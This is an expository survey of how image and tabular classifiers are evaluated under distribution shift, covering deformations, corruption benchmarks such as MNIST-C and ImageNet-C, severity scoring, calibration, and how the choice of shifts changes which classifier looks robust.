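Simard and colleagues trained networks on the deformed digits. A two-layer fully connected network had a test error of 1.6% when trained without distortions, 1.1% with shifted, rotated or skewed digits, and 0.7% with elastically deformed ones. For a convolutional network, the error was 0.6% with the simpler distortions and 0.4% with elastic ones. These results are also evidence that deformations of that strength preserve labels, since training on many wrongly labelled digits would probably not have halved the error. They are not evidence that labels survive deformations several times as strong, which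 can close the gap in a 3 or bend a 1 into another digit.

### Shear, rotation and translation

Linear movements are simpler than elastic ones because a single formula moves every point. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, applied three of them to the test half of the two-moons data, a standard artificial problem. Its examples are points in a plane that form two interlocking half circles, one for each class, and its features are the two coordinates. The alterations were:

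- a shear that replaces (x, y) by (x + 1.25y, y);
- an anticlockwise rotation by 30 degrees;
- a translation that adds 1 to x and subtracts 0.5 from y.

Rabanser and Papernot describe these as covariate shifts that preserve "label semantics". Each point keeps its label, which makes sense if the shift represents a camera knocked out of position. But the relation between coordinates and labels changes, so these are not covariate shifts in the strict sense.

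In scikit-learn's noise-free two-moons data, the upper moon is half of a circle around (0, 0) and the lower moon is half of a circle around (1, 0.5), both with radius 1. Translating the upper-moon point (0.87, 0.5) by (1, -0.5) moves it to (1.87, 0), which lies on the original lower moon. A good classifier should confidently answer "lower" there, but the test counts that answer as an error because it keeps the point's original label.

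A selective classifier can abstain when its confidence is low, and Rabanser and Papernot measured how well this removes errors. Under stronger shifts, abstaining worked less well, and the classifiers made wrong predictions with high confidence. On the two-moons data, at least some of that confidence is reasonable, because points have moved to where the other class was before the shift.

In the four-feature example, the same three changes to features 1 and 2 reduce accuracy only slightly, from 98.7% to 96.9% for the shear, 97.4% for the rotation and 97.0% for the translation. All three changes are reversible, so a classifier retrained on altered data would recover the 98.7%.

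Shear and rotation move an image's pixels instead of changing feature values, as in the geometric alterations of MNIST-C, a public set of altered digits. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) compared these movements with changes of brightness and contrast. For each kind of alteration, they trained a generator, a network that produces altered versions of an image. They then used a verification program to try to prove that a digit classifier gives the correct answer for every version within a distance δ of the generator's typical output. The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified MNIST digits had a successful proof.

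| Alteration | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| Blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |

The classifier appears to tolerate changes in brightness far better than movement. However, each alteration has its own generator, so δ = 0.2 can represent a stronger change in one row than in another. A missing certificate can also mean that the proof failed, not that the classifier makes a mistake. The ranking is plausible for a network trained on centred, upright digits, but the size of the gaps is hard to interpret.

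### The SAGE study and digits that change identity

Schreyer, Anderson and Thompson combined several shift families in *Generalization is not a universal guarantee* to test SAGE, a score for how closely a new example resembles a model's training data. They altered 8,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the test rows of Abalone.

| Alteration | Images | Abalone |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation 0.2 or 0.8 | Standard deviation 0.05 or 0.5 |
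| Inversion | 1 − x for every pixel | 1 − x for every feature |
| Elastic deformation | α = 50 or 200 | None |
| Flip | Horizontal or vertical | None |
| Blur | Gaussian, standard deviation 2 pixels | None |
| Brightness warp | CIFAR-10 only: solarisation, or reduction to four levels per colour | None |
| Missing columns | None | 1 or 3 |
| Rescaling | None | Factor of 2 or 0.5 |

SAGE scores each example using a trained network that compresses it to a few numbers, reconstructs it and predicts its label. The score is high if the compressed example lies near training examples, the reconstruction is accurate and the prediction is confident. Ordinary MNIST test images averaged 0.441, and altered ones averaged 0.075. Digits with mild elastic deformation stayed close to the training data and were among the highest-scoring altered images. Displacements four times as large moved digits clearly further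 away. Inverted and very noisy digits scored lowest.

The study also tests the usual kind of shift, in which only the test data are altered. A separate convolutional network, trained on unaltered MNIST digits, had an F1 score of 0.99 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on all eight kinds of altered digits combined. F1 combines the share of predictions for a class that are correct with the share of that class the network correctly identifies. Here it should be close to accuracy, although the matching charts report average precision, a related measure.

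Because the result pools all eight alterations, it does not show which ones caused the fall, and it gives no separate accuracy for mild or strong elastic deformation. If F1 averages across alterations as accuracy does, a network that scores 0.76 on all eight would get the same result as one that scores 0.99 on six and 0.07 on the other two.

Discarding images with a SAGE score below 0.05 raised F1 from 0.76 to 0.90 without any change to the network. The filter removes the most heavily altered digits, so the remaining ones are easier to classify.

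Schreyer and colleagues noticed that a flipped 5 can look like a 2, and vice versa. They called these images "imposters" and removed them before scoring, because a network that classified one as the digit it now resembles would be marked wrong. Their charts still show 64,000 altered images, which equals eight alterations of all 8,000 digits, so some of the results may include the imposters.

Some labels are still doubtful after the imposters are removed. By the study's classification, 0, 1 and 8 remain readable after either flip, and 3 remains readable after a vertical flip. A horizontally flipped 3 is unreadable, as is a 4, 6, 7 or 9 flipped either way. With about 800 test images per digit, the altered images include about 3,200 imposters and 7,200 unreadable flips. Once the imposters are removed, the unreadable flips make up nearly 12% of the remaining images. If the network misread all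 of them, they would account for about half of the fall from 0.99 to 0.76. The study's classification may be too strict, because many people would recognise a mirror-image 4 or 7.

Schreyer and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE cannot detect the imposters, because a flipped 5 resembles the 2s in the training set. They saw no imposters in CIFAR-10, where a mirrored horse still looks like a horse, and they expect few in more complex images.

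## Severity, repetition and scoring

A robustness test produces one accuracy for each alteration at each severity, and papers usually condense these into a single number. *PRIME* (2021), a paper on training methods, reports typical results for an ordinarily trained 18-layer convolutional network. The test data are CIFAR-10-C, a public set of CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of alteration at five severities.

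| Severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy over the 15 alterations | 95.0% | 87.4% | 81.7% | 75.7% | 68.3% | 56.7% |

Several scores can summarise such a curve:

- The absolute drop is clean accuracy minus shifted accuracy. At severity 5 it is 38.3 percentage points.
- The relative drop divides the absolute drop by clean accuracy, which gives 40.3%.
- The area under the accuracy-severity curve, divided by the range of severities, is an average over the whole range. With straight lines between the points, it is 77.8%.
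- The worst case is the lowest accuracy under any alteration in the test.

Both drops favour classifiers with low clean accuracy. *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models* (2021) measures robustness as shifted accuracy divided by clean accuracy, so a perfectly robust model scores 1, but so does a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. The ratios to baseline error in Levene and Harris's noise study had a similar flaw. A drop is therefore hard to interpret without the clean accuracy.

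The area under the curve depends on the lowest and highest severities tested. It also differs from a plain average when the severities are unevenly spaced. A test at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 has points closer together at the mild end, so a plain average gives mild shifts more weight than the area does.

Averages can also hide severe failures. *Meta-Calibration* (2021) compares training methods on 22 sets of altered CIFAR images. Average error ranged only from about 22% to 25% across the methods, but error on the worst set ranged from 65% to 83%. On small test sets, however, the lowest of many measured accuracies is usually too low, because each measurement is noisy. If a classifier's true accuracy is 90% under each of 20 shifts, and each shift has its own 30 test cases, the lowest of the 20 measured accuracies averages about 79%.

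### Mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced CIFAR-10-C and the larger ImageNet-C, along with a score that adjusts for the difficulty of each alteration. Let E(s, c) be a classifier's error rate under alteration c at severity s, and E_ref(s, c) the error rate of a reference model. The corruption error is

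CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_ref(s, c),

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 alterations, usually as a percentage. The reference model is AlexNet, an image network from 2012, which therefore scores 100. ResNet-50, a later and deeper network, scores 76.7.

Part of that improvement comes from better accuracy on ordinary images, where ResNet-50's error is 23.9% and AlexNet's is 43.5%. The relative mCE removes this part by subtracting each model's clean error first:

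relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E_clean] / Σₛ [E_ref(s, c) − E_ref,clean].

By this measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

They write that any reference model will do, but the choice can decide a ranking. Suppose classifier A has an error of 10% under noise and 30% under blur, and classifier B has 20% under both, so their plain averages are equal. If the reference model's errors are 20% and 60%, A scores 50 and B scores 67, so A looks better. If they are 60% and 20%, A scores 83 and B still scores 67, so B looks better. How the images are prepared matters too. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that papers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, states the source of its AlexNet figures, and gives the plain average error beside the mCE.

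Relative scores become unstable when the reference model loses very little accuracy. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) applied 15 alterations to the MNIST test images and used a small convolutional network as the reference. Of two networks trained on adversarial images, the one with the higher mean accuracy (81.1% against 80.1%) had the worse relative mCE (497 against 449). Brightness accounts for the whole reversal, contributing 238 of the 497 points and 189 of the 449. The reference network loses only 1.9 percentage points of accuracy on brightened digits, so dividing by its loss magnifies the other networks' losses.

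The published mean accuracies include the unaltered digits as a sixteenth test set. For the reference network, leaving them out lowers the mean from 91.2% to 90.7%.

### Why equal severities are not equally strong

*Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes*, by van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof, puts five alterations on one severity scale from 0 to 1. The table shows their effects on the four-feature example at severity s = 0.4, applied after standardisation. The paper gives no value for the basic noise level σ, so the table uses σ = 1.

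| Alteration | New value for a standardised value z | Mean squared change | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | (1 + s)z | 0.16 | 98.7% |
| Gaussian noise | z + e, where e has standard deviation σs | 0.16 | 95.7% |
| Masking | 0, with probability s | 0.40 | 87.2% |
| Permutation | A value from another row of the same column, with probability s | 0.80 | 79.2% |
| Outliers | z + 3 or z − 3, with probability s | 3.60 | 75.3% |

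A masking probability of 0.4 reduces performance by 11.5 percentage points, while a noise level of 0.4 reduces it by 3.1. The two settings are not equivalent, because masking probability is a share of values and noise level is a standard deviation, though they happen to use the same range.

The same numbered level in an image benchmark can affect accuracy differently depending on the type of noise. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, on ImageNet-C. Gaussian noise visibly lowered accuracy from level 3, but shot noise, which imitates the randomness of light, did so only from level 4. The paper leaves out level 5 because the alterations often hide the object.

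In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tried to measure the severity of alterations to aerial photographs used to test programs that find people. For nearly every alteration, they chose an image statistic, such as contrast, and checked that its average moved steadily in one direction from level 1 to level 3. This orders the levels of one alteration but does not make different alterations comparable. At level 3, smoke and dust left almost the same contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489), yet one detector found 39.1% of the people through smoke and 5.8% through dust.

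### Matching severities

One remedy is to choose severities that move the data equally far. In the table above, masking at 0.4 has a mean squared change of 0.40, the same as noise with a standard deviation of 0.63. That noise gives an accuracy of 91.1%, which is closer to masking's 87.2% but still higher. For larger changes, distance can be almost useless for predicting accuracy. Sign inversion, multiplication by 3 and noise with a standard deviation of 2 all have a mean squared change of 4 on standardised data. Their accuracies in the four-feature example are 1.3%, 98.7% and 69.8%, because accuracy also depends on the direction of the change.

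A distance is more informative when compared with the gap between classes. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) bases its score on this gap. The comparison helps set a sensible noise level for a new dataset, but it does not solve the problem of direction.

Another remedy is to match the loss of a reference model. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, built a new set of altered ImageNet pictures and chose the severities so that an ordinarily trained network would make about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. That network's error was 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new set. But the two sets were not equally hard for other networks, such as one trained with patches of noise on its images, which had an error of 49.3% on ImageNet-C and 56.6% on the new set.

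The same happens in the four-feature example. The usual classifier scores 87.2% under both noise with a standard deviation of 0.81 and masking at 0.4. But a classifier that uses only feature 1 scores 83.3% under that noise and 78.6% under that masking.

Severities can also be matched by how easily a statistical test detects the shift. The most successful method that Rabanser and colleagues tested in *Failing Loudly* passes images through a trained classifier and compares the class probabilities for altered and unaltered images. They averaged detection rates over MNIST and CIFAR-10, and over different shares of altered images. With 10,000 test images, the method detected small rotations, translations and zooms 93% of the time and medium noise 37%. With 100 images, the rates were 30% and 13%. A match by detectability therefore holds only for the method and sample size used.

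How easily a shift can be detected is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. Rabanser and colleagues applied their tests to the published MNIST split, which most researchers treat as random, and found a difference between the training and test images. The difference was clearest in the sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open and centred in the test set. A test on the pixels of these sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is corrected for testing 784 pixels.

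To judge whether a shift was harmful, they trained a second classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. They then checked the original classifier's accuracy on the images that the second one most confidently assigned to the shifted set. The MNIST shift was harmless by this check. They found another harmless shift in COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. The tests easily distinguished views between 0° and 175° from views between 180° and 355°, but the change did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

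A shift can also greatly reduce accuracy even though no test on the inputs alone can detect it, however many examples the test uses. The four-feature data, with both classes pooled, are symmetric around zero, so flipping the sign of every value leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged, but accuracy falls from 98.7% to 1.3%.

Since none of these methods gives a common scale, stating each severity in its own natural unit, with a simple reference model's accuracy beside it, is more informative. Vinaykumar and Kamasani give their three low-light levels as exposure losses of 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 stops, where each stop halves the light. At the third level, all three detectors found nobody, so their relative drops are all 100% and that level cannot rank them, though a milder one might.

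### Small test sets and repeated runs

If a classifier's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy on n independent test cases has a standard error of

√(a(1 − a)/n).

At 90% accuracy, the standard error is about 5.5 percentage points for 30 Iris flowers and 0.3 points for 10,000 MNIST images. If the classifier gets 27 of the 30 flowers right, Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 97%. Most differences in accuracy between reasonable classifiers on Iris are smaller than the width of that interval.

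Adding fresh noise to the same 30 flowers a thousand times does not solve this. It measures the average accuracy on those flowers very precisely, but says little more about other flowers. Researchers need to repeat the step whose variation they want to measure:

- A new split changes which rows the classifier trains on and which rows test it.
- A new training seed changes the random starting weights and the order of the training examples, with the split held fixed.
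- A new draw of the shift changes the noise values, the shuffled rows or the column order, with the classifier and test rows held fixed.

When each test case gets its own random noise, the score depends less on the particular draw as the test set grows. Adding test cases doesn't reduce this dependence when a single draw, such as one random column order, applies to the whole test set, so a larger test set can't replace more draws.

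Papers differ in what they repeat. Rabanser and colleagues used five random splits between validation and test data but kept the training data fixed. Vinaykumar and Kamasani resampled their test images 1,000 times to estimate sampling error and trained extra detectors to measure the effect of the seed. Mintun and colleagues averaged results over five training runs for the ImageNet networks they trained themselves. Two training methods, AugMix and Patch Gaussian, had errors on ImageNet-C of 49.2% and 49.3%, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.4 points, so these results don't show which method is better.

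Two classifiers are easier to compare when they receive the same altered cases. Suppose that A gets 90% of 1,000 cases right and B gets 88%. If they were tested on separate sets of cases, the two-point difference would have a standard error of 1.4 points and could easily be due to chance. If both classify the same cases, the difference depends only on the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If A alone is right on 30 cases and B alone on 10, the difference is 20 cases with a standard error of about √(30 + 10), or 6.3 cases, which puts it more than three standard errors from zero.

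Comparing two classifiers under a random shift requires giving both the same rows with the same noise. Vinaykumar and Kamasani compute the random seed for each altered image from the image's name, the alteration and the severity, so anyone can recreate identical images to test a new detector.

### Calibration under shift

Many classifiers also output a probability for each class. The probability of the predicted class is the classifier's confidence, and a classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, for example, 80% should be right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, groups the n test predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

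ECE = Σᵦ (nᵦ/n) · |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|,

where nᵦ is the number of predictions in bin b.

In the four-feature example, the exact probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + exp(−4x₁ − 2x₂)). A classifier that outputs this probability is perfectly calibrated on clean data. Sign inversion leaves its average confidence at 98.7% but lowers its accuracy to 1.3%, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.97. Multiplying every feature by 1.4 raises average confidence to 99.2% without changing any prediction, so calibration worsens while accuracy stays the same.

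ECE can mislead in other ways. A classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the class frequencies has an ECE of 0, which stays at 0 under every test-only shift because the labels do not change. ECE can also be too high when bins contain few cases. If 30 predictions fall into ten bins of three, all with a confidence of about 90%, even a perfectly calibrated classifier has an average ECE of about 0.15.

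*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods for producing reliable probabilities on rotated and shifted MNIST digits, with ten runs each. All the methods lost accuracy at similar rates, but their Brier scores differed clearly. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's outputs by a constant chosen on unaltered validation images, was well calibrated on ordinary test images. On shifted digits, it did worse than nearly every method other than the uncorrected network. A network with a probability distribution over its weights had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but the best Brier score under strong shift.

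Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting weights, did best on severely altered CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. Five networks gave most of the benefit.

How much calibration worsens depends on the shift. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) reports that the expected calibration error (ECE) of an 18-layer network rose from 0.007 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images to 0.034 at the strongest brightness level, which is about five times as high but still small. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) still describes the subject as largely under-studied.

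### Five alterations in one boxplot

Van der Lende and colleagues published their study in April 2025 to find out whether models that are well calibrated on ordinary data stay so under shift. They compared three kinds of model:

- A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, which gives an uncertainty with every prediction. A deep Gaussian process (DGP) feeds the output of one layer of such processes into the next, using random samples to pass the uncertainty along.
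- A deep sigma point process (DSPP) has the same layers but replaces the random samples with a small set of learned points.
- A deep ensemble averages ordinary neural networks, in this case ten for the seizure data and nine for the protein data.

The seizure data consist of 11,500 one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 values, and the task is to tell seizures from everything else. The protein data have 45,730 rows and nine features, and the task is to predict a distance between 0 and 21 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). The researchers trained on 80% of the rows of each dataset and tested on the rest. Lower is better in every column below except accuracy.

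| Model | Seizures: accuracy | Seizures: ECE | Proteins: mean absolute error | Proteins: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.976 | 0.040 | 5.525 | 0.112 |
| DSPP | 0.969 | 0.035 | 4.016 | 0.026 |
| DGP | 0.912 | 0.054 | 3.425 | 0.132 |

A fifth of the brain recordings show seizures, so a classifier that never predicts one would have an accuracy of 0.80. The ensemble classified about 16 more of the 2,300 test recordings correctly than the DSPP did, and each accuracy has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4 points if the recordings are independent. They probably are not, because the dataset's creators cut them from 500 longer recordings, and a random split puts pieces of the same longer recording in both the training and test sets. Vinaykumar and Kamasani avoided a similar problem with neighbouring video frames by keeping related images on the same side of the split.

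For the shift test, van der Lende and colleagues trained each model five times with different seeds. They applied the five alterations at severities of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, then drew one boxplot per model and severity from the 25 results. At severity 0 the alterations change nothing, so those 25 results are essentially five results, each repeated five times.

At higher severities, the box mixes variation between training runs with variation between alterations. Suppose that five runs gave identical classifiers in the four-feature example at s = 0.4. The boxplot would have its median at 87.2%, its box from 79.2% to 95.7%, and its whiskers at 75.3% and 98.7%. All of the spread would come from the alterations, but the plot would not show that outliers did the most damage and scaling did none.

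On the seizure data, the ensemble kept the highest accuracy at every severity. The DSPP's accuracy fell more sharply and had a wide spread under strong shifts, which the paper interprets as lower reliability. The spread could equally mean that one alteration, such as the outliers, greatly reduced the DSPP's accuracy while the others had little effect. Ovadia and colleagues also pooled many alterations in each boxplot, but theirs showed only the spread between alterations. For CIFAR-10-C, Rabanser and Papernot drew one test set per severity from all 15 alterations, which leaves only a combined result.

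The abstract and conclusion of the deep Gaussian process study differ on which method did best. The abstract credits the ensembles with "superior robustness in both performance and calibration" and describes the Gaussian process models as vulnerable. The conclusion says that DSPPs are often better calibrated than the other two methods and are reliable under moderate shifts.

The protein results explain much of the disagreement. The ensemble's calibration error stayed near 0.11 at every severity, while the DSPP's rose but remained the lowest at most severities. The ensemble's prediction error was also the most stable, but it was the highest throughout. The ensemble is therefore the more robust model only if robustness means changing little under shift rather than performing well after it. Stability at such a high error is weak evidence of robustness, since a model that makes little use of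 its inputs is little affected when they change. On seizures, the ensemble has the better accuracy under shift, but the DSPP has the lowest median ECE at most severities, so the abstract's claim about calibration is hard to support on either dataset.

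## How the choice of shift changes which classifier looks robust

The choice of alterations can decide which classifier looks robust, as two classifiers for the four-feature example show. Classifier A, the usual one, predicts the sign of 2x₁ + x₂. Classifier B predicts the sign of x₂ and uses no other feature. In the positive class, x₂ has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so B's clean accuracy is Φ(1) = 84.1%, compared with 98.7% for A.

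| Alteration | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| Noise with s = 1 on every feature | 94.3% | 76.0% |
| Feature 1 shuffled | 53.9% | 84.1% |
| Feature 2 shuffled | 94.9% | 50.0% |
| Feature 1 inverted | 9.0% | 84.1% |
| Feature 2 inverted | 91.0% | 15.9% |
| Features 1 and 2 swapped | 96.3% | 97.7% |

Noise increases the standard deviation of x₂ to √2, which gives B an accuracy of Φ(1/√2) = 76.0%. Changes to feature 1 alone cannot affect B. Swapping the two features improves B's accuracy because it moves the more informative feature to the position that B uses.

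An average over several alterations can favour either classifier. In a suite of four noise tests at s = 1 and one test with feature 1 inverted, B averages 77.6% and A 77.2%. Adding a fifth noise test puts A ahead, 80.1% to 77.4%. The choice of feature matters as much as the number of tests. If the researcher inverts each of the four features in turn instead of only feature 1, A averages 74.4% and B 67.1%.

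### Six networks on MNIST-C

Mu and Gilmer started with 31 alterations of MNIST digits and kept 15 for MNIST-C. They wanted alterations that lower the accuracy of neural networks, leave the digit readable, could plausibly occur, and cause different kinds of failure. In 2019 they used the set to compare an ordinary convolutional network with five alternatives that other researchers had proposed as defences against adversarial attack.

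Three of the defences were convolutional networks trained on attacked images. Two used PGD, which builds an attack in many small steps, and the third used a second network to generate the attacks. The fourth defence was a capsule network, in which groups of units represent parts of an object and their positions. The fifth, ABS, learns a model of how images of each digit arise and picks the digit whose model best fits the input.

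The means in this table come from the published accuracies and leave out the unaltered digits.

| | Ordinary | PGD, network 1 | PGD, network 2 | Generated attacks | Capsule | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 alterations | 90.7% | 78.8% | 77.5% | 80.0% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| Brightness | 97.3% | 44.6% | 10.4% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 98.1% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 65.2% | 50.1% | 62.3% | 16.3% | 52.1% |
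| Stripe | 91.5% | 62.5% | 80.2% | 76.3% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| Mean of the other 12 | 90.0% | 84.2% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 89.7% | 87.1% |
| Alterations on which it ranks first | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

All five defences have a lower mean score than the ordinary network, so Mu and Gilmer's conclusion that the defences make robustness worse is fair for the mean. But the ordinary network ranks first on only four of the 15 alterations. On Canny edges, which reduce a digit to its outline, it scores 67.2%, while all three networks trained on attacked images score about 80% or more.

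Much of the gap comes from brightness, fog and stripe, which all lighten parts of the black background. Without them, the capsule network moves from last place to second, 0.3 points behind the ordinary network. According to an explanation Mu and Gilmer cite for the PGD networks, almost all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a network can resist attacks that change each pixel only slightly by treating every pixel above about 0.5 as white and every other pixel as black. This does not protect it when the background becomes much lighter.

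Later defences also vary widely on these digits. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) tested seven ways of training a smoothed classifier, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. The paper's own method had the best average guarantee against small changes on MNIST-C, though by a smaller margin than on CIFAR-10-C. On brightened digits alone, accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 98.1% across the seven methods.

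### Different kinds of shift favour different methods

Wiles and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2021, with 19 methods, six image datasets and more than 85,000 trained models. They varied the mix of attributes in the training set and tested on all combinations equally often. Their three shifts were:

- spurious correlation, in which an attribute goes with the label in training but not in the test;
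- low-data drift, in which some values of an attribute are rare in training;
- unseen data shift, in which some values never appear in training.

No method was best under every shift. Under spurious correlation, the most consistent gains came from a network that learned to change one attribute of a training image without changing the others. Under low-data drift, they came from pretraining on ImageNet. Pretraining also did well on average under unseen data shift, but not on microscope images of tissue or photographs from wildlife cameras. Random colour changes during training were essential on two datasets of simple objects but harmful on the tissue images, perhaps because colour is informative there.

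The choice of label also affected how robust the methods looked. On one dataset of coloured shapes, every method named the colour perfectly when the shapes were new, but the methods made errors when they had to name the shape and the colours were new.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, sort shifts into two kinds and measure each. Let z be a feature that does not determine the label, and let p and q be its probability densities in training and testing. Diversity shift concerns values of z that occur in only one of the two:

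D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz.

Correlation shift concerns values that occur in both but have a different relation to the label:

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz.

Both measures run from 0 to 1. In the four-feature example, inverting feature 1 leaves its overall distribution unchanged and reverses the class odds at every value, so its diversity shift is 0 and its correlation shift is 0.95. Adding 100 to feature 3 moves it to values that practically never occur in training, so its diversity shift is almost 1, yet neither A nor B loses any accuracy. The measures describe the kind of shift, not how hard it is for a classifier, as Ye and colleagues point out.

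One study compared ordinary training with 15 algorithms designed for shifted data, on four datasets with mainly diversity shift and three with mainly correlation shift. Most of these algorithms use training data divided into groups, such as photographs and drawings. An algorithm gained a point for each dataset where it beat ordinary training by more than ordinary training's standard error, and lost a point for each dataset where it trailed by more than that.

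| Method | What it does during training | Diversity shift: score | Diversity shift: mean accuracy | Correlation shift: score | Correlation shift: mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Minimises the average loss | 0 | 70.5% | 0 | 63.1% |
| RSC | Hides the features the network relies on most | +2 | 71.1% | −1 | 61.4% |
| MMD | Makes internal features similar across groups | +2 | 69.7% | −1 | 68.5% |
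| VREx | Penalises differences in loss between groups | −1 | 70.0% | +1 | 71.7% |
| GroupDRO | Concentrates on the group with the highest loss | −1 | 68.9% | +1 | 63.7% |
| IRM | Seeks features with the same relation to the label in every group | −1 | 70.3% | 0 | 73.0% |

No algorithm had a positive score on both diversity shift and correlation shift. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that a benchmark needs both, which seems right, but the scores are a weak basis for matching algorithms to shifts. MMD scores better than ordinary training under diversity shift and worse under correlation shift, but the order reverses when the two are compared by mean accuracy. This happens because the score ignores the size of a difference, so a 0.2-point gain on one dataset cancels a 4.3-point loss on another.

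The results under correlation shift also depend heavily on Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset of red and green digits. VREx scored 56.3% on it, while ordinary training scored 29.9%. On the two photo datasets, neither VREx nor GroupDRO differed from ordinary training by more than the standard error.

### Rankings that change with severity

Two classifiers can also swap ranks within one shift family. If a researcher adds noise to feature 1 alone, B's accuracy stays at 84.1% and A's is Φ(5/√(5 + 4s²)), which is 95.2% at s = 1, 86.2% at s = 2 and 78.3% at s = 3. The two accuracies are equal at s = √5, or about 2.24. With equal noise on every feature, A is more accurate than B at every severity.

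*Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) looked for such changes in neural networks. The study added Gaussian noise to MNIST digits at ten severities, with standard deviations (s) from 0.08 to 0.8, and clipped the results to the range 0 to 1. It trained networks with more than 20 algorithms on clean digits and digits with the weakest noise, so training already included a little of the shift. For the results below, it trained 20 networks with each algorithm and kept the three that did best at s = 0.32.

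| Training method | Small network: s = 0.32 | s = 0.40 | s = 0.48 | ResNet-50: s = 0.32 | s = 0.40 | s = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% | 78.8% | 50.6% | 30.5% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |
| VREx | 90.1% | 74.3% | 53.4% | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |

CAD removes information about which group an image came from, and Mixup trains on blends of two images. With the small network, CAD is 0.9 points ahead at s = 0.32 but more than ten points behind at the next step, s = 0.48. The early lead is within the variation between networks, so the two methods were probably about equal at 0.32, but a test that stopped there would have missed the later gap. With ResNet-50, Mixup starts ahead and CAD overtakes it, but the three networks for each method differed so much that this may be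 chance.

The architecture affected the rankings more than the severity of the shift did. Among the nine methods with published figures at s = 0.32, switching from the small network to ResNet-50 moved ordinary training from eighth to second and CAD from first to eighth.

In the same study, training a network on strong shifts generally protected it from weaker ones when the shift was noise, but not when it was rotation. Networks trained on upright and strongly rotated digits could do worse on slightly rotated digits than networks trained on upright digits alone. On CIFAR-10 images altered to imitate low light, training with a moderate shift helped with milder ones, but training with the strongest shift lowered accuracy even on unaltered images.

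Whether pretrained networks looked more robust also depended on the shift. CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, did about as well on clean digits with only a final linear layer trained on MNIST as a network trained entirely on MNIST. With noise of just 0.08, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP fell more than 40 points behind. Under rotation, pretrained networks were slightly worse at small and moderate angles but much better at large ones. The study suggests that this is because noisy images are rare in CLIP's training data and rotated ones are more common. The comparison does not isolate that cause, because all of the MNIST networks' weights were trained on the digits, but only CLIP's last layer was.

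More recent networks show the same mixture of stable and changing rankings. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 ImageNet classifiers on pictures from an image generator. To produce 14 shifts at five severities, they trained small add-ons to the generator that each gradually introduce one change, such as snow or a cartoon style. They filtered out pictures that no longer showed the right object, and a human check suggested that about 1% of the remaining pictures still had this problem.

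The compared networks kept the same order at every severity of the cartoon style. For the painting style, a standard vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, did best at low severity and worst at high severity. Dünkel and colleagues treated two networks as tied when their accuracy ranges, each extending one standard error either side of the measured accuracy, overlapped. If two equally accurate networks were tested on independent images, their ranges would fail to overlap about 16% of the time, so chance could explain some of the smaller changes in rank, though the ViT's fall from first to last is harder to explain by chance.

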